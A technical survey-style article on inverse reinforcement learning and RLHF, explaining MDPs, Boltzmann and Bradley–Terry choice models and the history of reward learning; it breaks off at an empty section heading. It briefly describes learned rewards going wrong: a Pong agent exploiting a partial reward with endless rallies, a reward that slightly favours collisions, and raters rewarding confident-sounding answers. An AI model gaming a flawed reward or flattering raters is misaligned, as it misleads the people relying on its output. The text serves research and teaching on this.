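# Inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback: how the two ways of learning a reward are related, and how both can learn the wrong one

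## What reward learning is, and the terms it needs

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that uses what people do or say to work out what an AI system should aim for. It is used in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives each step or outcome a number representing how much somebody wants it. In chess the rule is simple: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that programs playing against themselves under this rule came to outplay every human. Most of what people want from machines has no such rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where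 the reward would have to be a function of a robot's sensor readings, but nobody knows which function. It is even harder to write a reward function for being helpful.

A reward for driving is also hard to write, even though crashes and minutes are easy to count. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) wrote that a full reward would have to weigh progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' comfort, and the effects on everyone outside the car. The weights would depend on the region and on whose interests count. They then examined reward functions that researchers had published for self-driving cars. For nine of these, they could compare a trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash the higher score. None of the nine required safer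 driving than that of a legally drunk American teenager, though one was for a racing game, where safe driving wasn't a requirement. All eight teams that explained how they chose their reward had tuned it by trial and error.

### Two ways to get a reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. If a driver goes the long way round every morning to avoid a steep hill, an algorithm can estimate from enough such choices how many extra minutes she will accept to avoid the hill. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google applied IRL to about 110 million trips on a road network of 200 million states. The older system chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties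 for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, and its route matched the driver's in about 43% of car trips. The learned reward raised this to just under 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people's judgements, such as a rater's choice of the better of two chatbot answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student whose professor has asked about a late assignment. One answer suggests offering an apology, a reason and a new date, while the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. Many such choices are used to learn a reward function that scores answers, and the chatbot is then trained to score well. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors,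 who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, with nine answers giving 36 pairs. The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

An advantage of judging over demonstrating is that people can often recognise behaviour they could not produce themselves. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons between short video clips, so nobody had to demonstrate the flip by controlling the robot.

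### The decision problem and its parts

Both methods describe the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP by six parts: the possible states of the world, the available actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, the reward function, and a discount γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

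A driver at a junction gets a reward of −1 for each minute on the road. The main road takes four minutes to reach a bridge, where a queue adds another ten. The back road takes fourteen minutes. The drive to the bridge, the queue and the back road each count as one step, and γ is 0.9.

| Term | Meaning | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | The probability of each action in each state | "Always take the main road" |
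| Return, G | The sum of rewards along one course of events, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t | Main road: −4 + 0.9 × (−10) = −13. Back road: −14 |
| Value, V(s) | The expected return from state s onwards under a given policy | −13 for a driver who always takes the main road; −13.5 for one who tosses a coin |
| Q-function, Q(s, a) | The expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards | −14 for the back road |
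| Advantage, A(s, a) | Q(s, a) − V(s): how much better or worse the action is than what the policy achieves from that state | −1 for the back road, if the policy is "always the main road" |

Q(s, a) is the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest attainable Q, and a star marks its functions, as in Q\*. Here the optimal policy takes the main road only because the driver discounts future rewards. At γ = 1, both roads give a total reward of −14, so she has no reason to prefer either. An observer who sees her choose the main road and wrongly believes that she does not discount may conclude that she likes bridges.

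### A language model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a policy as the table defines it, and Zeng and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the response as the action. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on this kind of problem. In each episode, the model responded to a randomly chosen customer prompt, the learned reward function scored the response, and the episode ended. Because each episode has only one step, there are no later rewards to discount, and the Q-value of a response is its reward. Its advantage is that reward minus the average reward over the responses the model would give to the same prompt.

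Researchers call this one-step version a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) sets it up so that the next prompt has no connection with the previous response, but in a real conversation people's next question depends a good deal on the answer they have just read.

A finer version treats each token as an action. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), the state is "The color of the sky", and the model adds "is", then "blue". The transition function is deterministic, since it only appends the token. The discount now matters, because a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300 when γ = 1, but less when γ is below 1. The reward still arrives only at the end of the response (*A Survey of Reinforcement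 Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). In both versions, an engineer can write down every part of the MDP except the reward.

### The behavioural model

Researchers infer a person's reward function from behaviour they can observe, such as the route someone drove or the button someone pressed. To do this, they must assume how the behaviour is related to the reward. This assumption is called the behavioural model. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that every reward learning method, including RLHF, has to make assumptions about human psychology, and that some of them will probably be wrong.

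The simplest assumption is that people always choose the best option. It breaks at the first slip. If the driver takes the back road once, no reward function that makes the main road strictly better can fit her behaviour. Most work therefore assumes some form of noisy optimality, and the commonest form is the Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)), with the sum running over all available actions a′.

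The number β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. With two options, that probability becomes a logistic function of the gap in reward between them, 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)). The two roads at the junction differ by 1, so a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the main road on 73% of mornings if her β is 1, and on 88% if it is 2. The same probabilities apply to a rater choosing between two chatbot answers whose rewards differ by 1. In that use the formula is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it is the usual way to fit a reward to comparisons.

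The exponentials can be derived from a model of how people choose. In Zeng and colleagues' derivation of the two-option rule, a person feels the reward of each option plus a random disturbance, and picks the option with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the logistic formula. The formula is the same whatever the disturbance stands for. In IRL, the disturbance usually stands for error. In the economists' version, which Rawat and Rust compare with IRL, the chooser makes no error, but acts on things that she can see and the observer cannot. The driver on the back road, for example, may have made a mistake, or she may have heard the traffic news.

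Two of its properties matter for everything built on it. First, the choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, so adding the same amount to every option's value doesn't change them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore could shift their reward function until the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero, but that zero is a convention, not a finding about the contractors. Second, β is always multiplied by the gap in value. A gap of 2 at β = 1 and a gap of 1 at β = 2 both give 88%, so we can't tell from these choices alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

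The rule also implies that the probability of a mistake falls toward zero as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues thought their raters might press the wrong button however clear the case, so they assumed that one answer in ten was random. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

The same data can support different conclusions about reward, depending on such assumptions. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all the contractors shared one reward function, and every pair of answers differed equally in reward, then each contractor picked the better answer about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). If instead they never made mistakes but wanted different things, then the 72.6% reflects their different views of what a good answer is, and there is no single reward to find.

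From here on, β means only the inverse temperature. Rawat and Rust use β for the discount, and Ouyang and colleagues use it for the weight of a penalty in training.

### Copying people and finding out what they want

An inferred reward can be used for imitation or for preference elicitation. Imitation aims to produce a system that behaves as the person does. Skalse and Abate point out that for this purpose it hardly matters whether the reward matches anyone's true intentions, as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour. Preference elicitation aims to learn what the person wants, so the reward has to match their true intentions.

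Economists have long made a similar distinction, which Rawat and Rust illustrate with Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so a summary of how Danes behave now gives little evidence of what they would do under a low tax. One study first estimated what car owners wanted, then used those estimates to simulate other tax rates. It found that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. This result is credible only if the estimated preferences are the real ones.

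Suppose our driver avoids a shortcut because she has never heard of it. A system that copies her will avoid it too, and she is no worse off than before. A system that infers she dislikes such streets may steer her away from them in every city she visits. Something similar happened in the Google Maps work. The map wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because of a gate, but the gate never closes and drivers kept using the road. The algorithm made up for the error by putting a large positive reward on the gated stretch. This reward predicts routes very well, but it is wrong about what drivers want, since nobody was driving there for the gate. If someone corrected the map and left the reward in place, the system could start sending extra traffic down the road.

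The headline accuracy figure in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* counts a route as correct only if it exactly matches the one driven, so it measures imitation. The paper acknowledges that some of the learned rewards will not reflect users' true preferences, and the accuracy figure cannot show how many.

RLHF has the same gap. The reward functions of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. These are good results for predicting raters, but the raters were themselves guessing what a customer had meant by a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues claim to capture only the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. If raters tend to favour confident-sounding answers, a reward function that scores for a confident tone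 will predict their choices better, which becomes a problem when a chatbot is trained on that score.

A system that only imitates people is limited to what they already manage to do. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that an algorithm can recover a person's preferences accurately even when the person acts on them badly, and can then find a policy that satisfies those preferences better than the one it observed. This is very useful if the inferred reward is right.

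Judging whether the learned reward is right means asking three questions about IRL and RLHF. First, how are the two related, given that both use the Boltzmann rule? Second, where do their assumptions about people differ? IRL assumes that the driver knows the roads and plans as far as the bridge, while RLHF assumes only that the rater compares two finished texts by their worth rather than by how they read. Third, what happens when a system optimises a wrong reward? This question remains even when people are modelled carefully, because several reward functions can fit the same choices equally well, even with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this partial identifiability in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

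## 1998 to 2010: inferring a reward from demonstrations

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as the problem of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Arora and Doshi (2018) survey later methods that cope with faulty observations or an incomplete model of the environment. In the first decade, though, much of the trouble came from the earliest algorithms' assumption that the agent behaves optimally, which people rarely do.

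### Perfect demonstrators

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from the easiest case, in which the observer knows what the agent does in every state and knows that this policy is optimal. They asked which reward functions would make the policy optimal.

To keep the algebra short, let the reward depend only on the state, and write a₁ for whatever the agent does in each state. The policy is optimal if no other action ever has a higher Q-value. The reward part of Q(s, a) is the same whatever the agent does, so only the values of the next states matter. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, proves that the policy is optimal exactly when

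P₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a.

V is a column of numbers giving the value of each state under the observed policy. P₁ and Pₐ are tables with one row per state. Each row lists the probabilities of the next states, given the observed action for P₁ and action a for Pₐ. The inequality has to hold in every row.

The values depend in turn on the rewards. An agent that keeps to the policy gets V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. Substituting this for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

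(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Reading from right to left, R is the list of rewards, the inverse matrix adds up the discounted rewards that the policy collects from each state onwards, and P₁ − Pₐ compares where the observed action leads with where action a would lead.

A reward of zero in every state satisfies the condition for any policy, because a matrix times a column of zeros is a column of zeros, and 0 ≥ 0. Under this reward, all policies are equally good. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states.

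Suppose a cat chooses each hour whether to spend the next one in the kitchen or the garden, and always chooses the kitchen. With only two states, the condition for this behavior to be optimal simplifies to R(kitchen) ≥ R(garden). Rewards of 5 for the kitchen and 3 for the garden satisfy it, as do 1 and −100, or 0 and 0.

Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and proposed "natural heuristics" for picking one reward from the set. Their margin criterion selects the reward under which the observed action beats the best alternative by the most, summed over all states. Since doubling every reward doubles the margin, the method also needs a cap on the size of rewards. A simplicity criterion, explained in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, subtracts a penalty equal to the sum of the rewards' absolute values times an adjustable weight c. The result is a linear program, which a computer can solve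 efficiently.

For the cat, the total margin is 2γ × (R(kitchen) − R(garden)), so each unit of reward for the kitchen, or of negative reward for the garden, adds 2γ to the score and incurs a penalty of c. If c is below 2γ, the method gives the kitchen the highest reward allowed and the garden the lowest. If c is above 2γ, it gives both a reward of zero. The engineer's choice of c therefore determines whether the method infers the strongest possible preference for the kitchen or no preference at all, even though a cat with a mild preference for the kitchen would behave in exactly the same way.

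Ramachandran and Amir later proved that when the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward for an observer who believed beforehand that most states have rewards close to zero (a Laplacian prior). That belief may be reasonable for a cat, but the observer didn't learn it from the cat's behavior.

### Matching the demonstrator without finding the reward

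Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to produce good behaviour without resolving the ambiguity. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). For a driver, the features φ might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. The unknown weights w determine how much each feature matters.

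Every policy then has a list of feature expectations, μ: the discounted amount of each feature that it produces on average. Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is simply w·μ. If a learner spends as much time in each lane as the demonstrator and hits as many cars, its value is the same as the demonstrator's, whatever the weights are. An approximate match is enough. Suppose that the weights' absolute sizes add up to at most 1, and that the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's. Then

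|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ ε.

This holds for every such w at once, so it holds for the true one.

To get the match, the algorithm starts from a random policy and looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights let the demonstrator beat every policy in the collection by more than ε. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* likens the reward in each round to a classifier that can tell the demonstrator from the learner's attempts. The comparison is a good one, because the reward need not have much to do with what anyone wants.

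The number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. With 15 features, γ at 0.9 and an allowed error of a tenth of the highest possible return, their formula still gives about 19,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence. Their driving experiments used only one demonstration of each style. One author drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. The learner picked up each style, though a person chose the final policy by inspecting the candidates. The nasty demonstrator scored 0.117 on the collision feature, and its imitator scored 0.133.

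In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and the learned policy did the same. The learned reward had a weight of 0.81 for the middle lane and 0.009 for collisions, so it slightly rewarded crashing, although the driver had only been indifferent to it. The other lanes had weights of −0.28 and −0.51, while driving off the road had weights of only −0.01 on the left and −0.02 on the right. Judging by these lane and off-road weights alone, a car that optimised this reward would drive off the road rather than change lanes if roadworks closed the middle lane. The two-minute demonstration could not have ruled this out, because the driver stayed in the middle lane throughout.

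Abbeel and Ng wrote that their algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the underlying reward, and that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights. Their guarantee covers imitation in the environment where the demonstration took place. It also ties the learner to the demonstrator's standard, because a learner that matches the demonstrator's features matches the accidents too.

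### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Abbeel and Ng only assumed that the demonstrator was trying to optimise, "without necessarily succeeding". A single optimal policy will usually not have the same average features as a person who sometimes makes mistakes, so the algorithm has to mix policies, picking one at random with set probabilities at the start of each trip. It might imitate a careful driver who has the occasional scrape by driving perfectly on most days and recklessly on the rest. Many mixtures give the same averages, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the method had no way to choose among them.

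Ramachandran and Amir put the mistakes into the behavioural model instead. They assumed that the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule on Q\* (they write α for β). By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a reward R after seeing the behaviour is then proportional to

exp(β × the sum of Q\*(s, a) over the observed choices) × the prior probability of R,

with each choice's probability properly normalised. The answer is a whole distribution over rewards, and the prior is out in the open. Ramachandran and Amir suggested, for instance, a prior with peaks at low and high rewards for tasks in which a few states are goals and the rest are not.

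Allowing for noise also gives the observer evidence against the zero reward. Suppose the cat chooses the kitchen over the garden nine times out of ten. Under the Boltzmann rule, a reward of zero makes the two choices equally likely, so any particular sequence of ten choices has probability 1 in 1,024. A reward gap that implies a 90% chance of the kitchen makes the observed sequence about 40 times as probable. The one trip to the garden makes the cat's behaviour more informative, because it lets an observer who already knows β estimate how strong the preference is.

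Other ambiguities remain. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, an agent keeps returning to a state from which it moves at random to one of three others, and a high reward at any of the three would explain why. They recommended averaging the candidate rewards over the distribution, and proved that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward also does best on average across the candidates. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. In the example, though, the mean gives all three states a moderate reward, which may not be what anyone actually prefers.

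They tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrators were programs with built-in flaws, such as planning only a fixed number of steps ahead. The method inferred rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and those rewards led to better policies. But it requires a lot of computation, because checking a candidate reward means working out the optimal Q-function for it. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Bayesian IRL had still worked only in relatively simple environments.

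### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Ziebart and colleagues kept Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the demonstrator's features, but used a probability distribution over whole routes instead of a mixture of policies. Many distributions match the features, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread-out one. It makes some routes more likely than others only as far as the match requires.

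Let ζ be a route, f(ζ) its feature counts (miles of motorway, number of left turns and so on) and f̃ the average counts in the demonstrations. Assume for now that actions have certain results. The task is to maximise the entropy −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) subject to two constraints, that Σ P(ζ)f(ζ) = f̃ and that the probabilities add up to 1. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here w for the features and η for the total, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

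−log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + η = 0.

Solving for P(ζ) gives exp(w·f(ζ)) × exp(η − 1). The second factor is the same for every route and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so

P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(ζ)) over all possible routes.

The derivation did not assume a reward, and the weights w entered it only as Lagrange multipliers, but w·f(ζ) acts as the route's total reward. Routes with equal reward are equally probable, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward. This is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole routes, with β absorbed into the size of w.

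What remains is to find w. The average log-probability of the observed routes is

L(w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w).

The derivative of w·f̃ is f̃. The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ f(ζ) exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), which is Σ P(ζ)f(ζ), the average features of the routes that the model predicts. Therefore

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ)f(ζ),

or observed features minus expected features. If taxi drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways and tries again. L has no false peaks, so this procedure climbs to the best fit. There the two sides are equal, the features match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

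The observed features are a simple average over the data. Z and the expected features that come from it are harder to compute, because Z is a sum over every route the driver could have taken. With a two-way choice at each of 50 junctions, there are about a million billion routes, whereas the sum for a rater's choice between two chatbot answers has only two terms. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing the routes by working backwards from the destination. For each state they computed the sum over all ways of continuing from it, reusing the sums already computed for its neighbours. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state. Even so, every change to w changes Z, so the computer has to solve the planning problem again after each update. Gleave and Toyer explain that where there are too many states to list, later methods estimate the expected features from samples,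 and keep training a policy to supply them.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. To save time, they compared each observed route only with a fixed class of reasonably good ones. They tested the model on 7,403 trips kept out of the training data. Its most probable route shared at least 90% of its distance with the driver's route on 53.0% of these trips, compared with 43.1% for predicting the fastest route and 50.4% for a model with the Boltzmann rule on Q\*.

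### When chance decides the outcome

The derivation assumed that the result of every action is certain. For roads with some randomness, Ziebart and colleagues offered an approximation: multiply exp(w·f(ζ)) by the probability of the chance events along the route. Gleave and Toyer show how this goes wrong. A traveller can take a safe path of two steps to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Inside the exponential, the probability of one-half becomes a penalty of log 2, about 0.69, which a high enough reward can outweigh. The formula treats the outcome of the shortcut as if the traveller could choose it. If she discounts steeply enough, it predicts that she will mostly reach the goal by the shortcut, although no policy can do that more than half the time. An observer who fitted this model to cautious travellers could explain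 why they avoided the shortcut only by adjusting the reward.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, supplied the remedy. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the person's actions, given what she knows when she takes each of them. Maximising it while matching features leads to a policy that Gleave and Toyer write as a pair of equations:

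Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected V_soft of the next state

V_soft(s) = log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a)), with the sum running over the available actions.

The probability of an action is exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)). These are the usual equations for an optimal policy, except that a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the hard maximum. The model now averages over chance outcomes, so the shortcut is worth −49.5 before discounting and gets almost no probability. The gradient is still the observed features minus the expected features. When each action has only one possible result and the trip starts from a known place, the policy produces exactly the same route probabilities as the 2008 model.

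### Three models of one driver

By 2010, researchers had three standard behavioural models: the optimal demonstrator of Ng and Russell, Ramachandran and Amir's demonstrator who is Boltzmann-rational on the optimal Q-function, and the maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator. The two noisy models are similar and easy to confuse. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the difference with a small road map. A driver can take a direct road from A to B, or another road that later forks into two, which makes three routes. If all three are equally good, the optimal model allows any split among them, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. Under the Boltzmann rule on Q\*, the driver takes each of the two roads at A half the time, then splits again at the fork, so the direct route gets 50% and the others 25% each.

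The contrast is sharper if the direct route takes 10 minutes and each of the other routes takes 10.5. With a reward of −1 per minute, β = 1 and no discounting, the models predict the following.

| Behavioural model | Probability of an action | Direct road | Road that forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only actions with the highest Q\* | 100% | 0% |
| Boltzmann-rational on Q\* | Proportional to exp(βQ\*) | 62% | 38% |
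| Maximum causal entropy | exp(Q_soft − V_soft) | 45% | 55% |

Under maximum causal entropy, most drivers take the road that forks, although both routes along it are half a minute slower. The soft maximum of two equal options is higher than either by log 2, so the fork adds the equivalent of 0.69 minutes to that road's value, which outweighs the half-minute delay.

An observer has to infer the reward from the drivers' choices. Suppose two observers see 55% of drivers take the road that forks, and both assume the same β. The one who assumes maximum causal entropy will infer that the direct road is better by half a minute. The one who assumes the Boltzmann rule on Q\* will infer that the direct road is worse by about 0.2 minutes.

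Ziebart and colleagues regarded the 50/25/25 split as a defect, because a route's probability then depends on where the roads branch, and the same routes get different probabilities on the return trip from B to A. Their taxi results favour the maximum-entropy model by 2.6 percentage points. But that model also gives an odd result if the two branches only pass a small park on its left and right. When all the routes are equally good, it still predicts that two drivers in three will take the road that leads to the park.

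### The economists' version

Economists had been inferring preferences from sequences of choices for some time. Russell's *Learning agents for uncertain environments* cites Sargent's 1978 paper on estimating firms' demand for labour, and a 1994 paper by John Rust on whether people follow Bellman's principle of optimality, the principle behind Q\*. The economists' counterpart of IRL is dynamic discrete choice, the approach Rawat and Rust used to compare the two fields.

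Here, the random part of each road's value represents what the driver can see and the observer cannot. If these random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with a mean of zero, then her expected value at a junction before she looks is exactly log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), which is the equation for V_soft. Each action therefore has the same probability under dynamic discrete choice as under maximum causal entropy, so no amount of choice data can distinguish the two models.

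In the economists' version, the fork's 0.69 minutes is the value of being able to choose there. A driver who reaches the fork will see which branch is clearer that morning, so having both available is worth more to her than either branch alone. If the randomness instead represents lapses of attention, the fork adds no value for her, and the Boltzmann rule on Q\* describes her choices better.

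## 2012 to 2022: inferring a reward from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning needs somebody who can do the task at least roughly, and nobody can do this with a swarm of small robots. The goal applies to the swarm as a whole, so an engineer can hardly work out what to reward each robot for, or demonstrate the right behaviour by steering one of them. But a person watching the swarm can often see that one attempt went better than another. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) gave this as their reason for learning from rankings.

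Comparisons are also easier to give than scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues report that people in early experiments struggled to score small differences in quality consistently.

However, each comparison carries very little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other answer gives Cyril Ramaphosa's name and adds that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user prefers the second, but we can't tell from this choice alone whether she liked the correct name, the caution or the length.

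### The statistics of choosing between two things

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of such choices in 1927. Each option produces an impression whose strength varies around an average, following a normal distribution, and the person picks the option whose impression is stronger at that moment. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a simpler formula, in which each option has a positive score p and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). R. Duncan Luce extended this in 1959 to choices among any number of options. If we write each score as exp(r), Bradley and Terry's formula becomes the Boltzmann rule for two options.

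The formula follows from Thurstone's picture if the variation has a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. Suppose a rater's impression of answer A is r_A + ε_A and her impression of B is r_B + ε_B. The two disturbances are independent, and each falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Let g be the gap r_A − r_B. She picks A whenever ε_B is less than ε_A + g. If ε_A = x, this happens with probability exp(−e^(−x−g)). Averaging over x, which has density e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)), gives

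P(A over B) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)(1 + e^(−g))) dx.

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−g))) from zero to infinity, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), the logistic function of the gap g. Dividing the disturbances by β replaces g with βg.

Thurstone's normal distribution gives almost the same curve. Once the scales match, the two never differ by more than about one percentage point, so telling them apart would take thousands of comparisons. The logistic version is popular mainly because it is easy to compute.

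However, the model makes strong assumptions about people, including that their preferences are transitive. If raters choose A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, the odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, so the model predicts that they will choose A over C nine times in ten. No set of rewards can represent a cycle. Suppose three raters rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although each rater has clear preferences.

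With more than two options, the same derivation gives A a probability of exp(r_A) / Σ exp(r). The odds between A and B are then exp(r_A − r_B), regardless of the other options. Suppose a rater picks a short answer over a long one half the time, and we add a copy of the long answer with one comma changed. She would presumably still pick the short one about half the time, but the formula predicts a third. This error arises because the formula treats the disturbances as independent, when she really feels the same way about both long answers. The same problem led to the prediction that two drivers in three would head towards the park.

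### From rankings to deep reinforcement learning

Akrour and colleagues' algorithm works in rounds. The robot makes an attempt, the expert judges whether it beats the best one so far, and the algorithm fits a score to all the judgements. The score is w·u, where w is a list of weights and u lists the fraction of time the attempt spent in each kind of situation. The algorithm chooses small weights that put each preferred attempt at least one point ahead of its rival, with a penalty for each shortfall, rather than using the Bradley–Terry model. It then chooses the next attempt by estimating how good the best attempt will look once the expert has answered.

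Akrour and colleagues compared their ranking algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's method on two simulated problems, getting a car up a hill and choosing doses of a cancer drug over twelve months. Abbeel and Ng's method, which started with an expert demonstration, found an optimal policy after about seven rounds for the car and two for the drug. The ranking algorithm caught up after about 15 rankings on both problems. This is encouraging, but the problems were small, and the "expert" doing the ranking was a program that always ranked by the true goal.

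Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks and real people. Instead of whole attempts, their raters compared clips of one to two seconds. Two neural networks trained side by side, one as the policy and one as the reward function r̂. The predicted probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / (exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2)),

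and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

−Σ [μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)],

with the sum running over all comparisons. If the rater preferred clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If she called it a tie, both are one half. If she could not tell, the comparison is thrown away. Fitting the reward is therefore ordinary classification, and unlike the IRL methods of the previous decade it does not require solving a planning problem after each update.

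Raters needed some time to understand a clip, so very short clips wasted their effort, while longer ones took proportionally longer to judge. As a compromise, Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to clip length. Comparisons of single frames gave much worse results than the same number of comparisons of clips.

The researchers trained three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs to show, they drew about ten candidates for every pair they needed and picked those on which the networks' predictions varied most. They called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

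The tests covered eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 human comparisons each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On the robotics tasks, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, but in the racing game Enduro it beat an agent trained with the same algorithm on the real score.

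The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward network captured only part of the goal, and maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. One agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

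### Judging a clip by the sum of its rewards

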